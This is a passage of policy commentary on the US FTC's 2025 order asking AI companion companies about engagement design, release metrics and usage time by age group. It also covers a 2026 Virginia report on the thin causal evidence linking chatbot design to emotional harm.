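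The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has asked companies about their AI companions but has so far set no standard for wellbeing. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report on companions, using its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asks how each company plans to make chats longer or more frequent, and which metrics and thresholds it uses to decide whether a version is fit for release. It counts excessive use as a possible negative impact and asks for any research on negative impacts.

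The order also asks for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile minutes of use for each age group. These are more useful than an average because the 95th percentile shows how long the heaviest users spend on the product. But a company that has never measured its users' wellbeing can truthfully answer that it has no research on it.

Lawmakers who wanted to go further would have little causal evidence for doing so. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) finds little scientific support so far for general causal links between design features and emotional harm. It does note growing evidence of correlations and an emerging consensus that engagement-maximising design is a concern. Companies could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing the results of their release tests, including results for versions they blocked.
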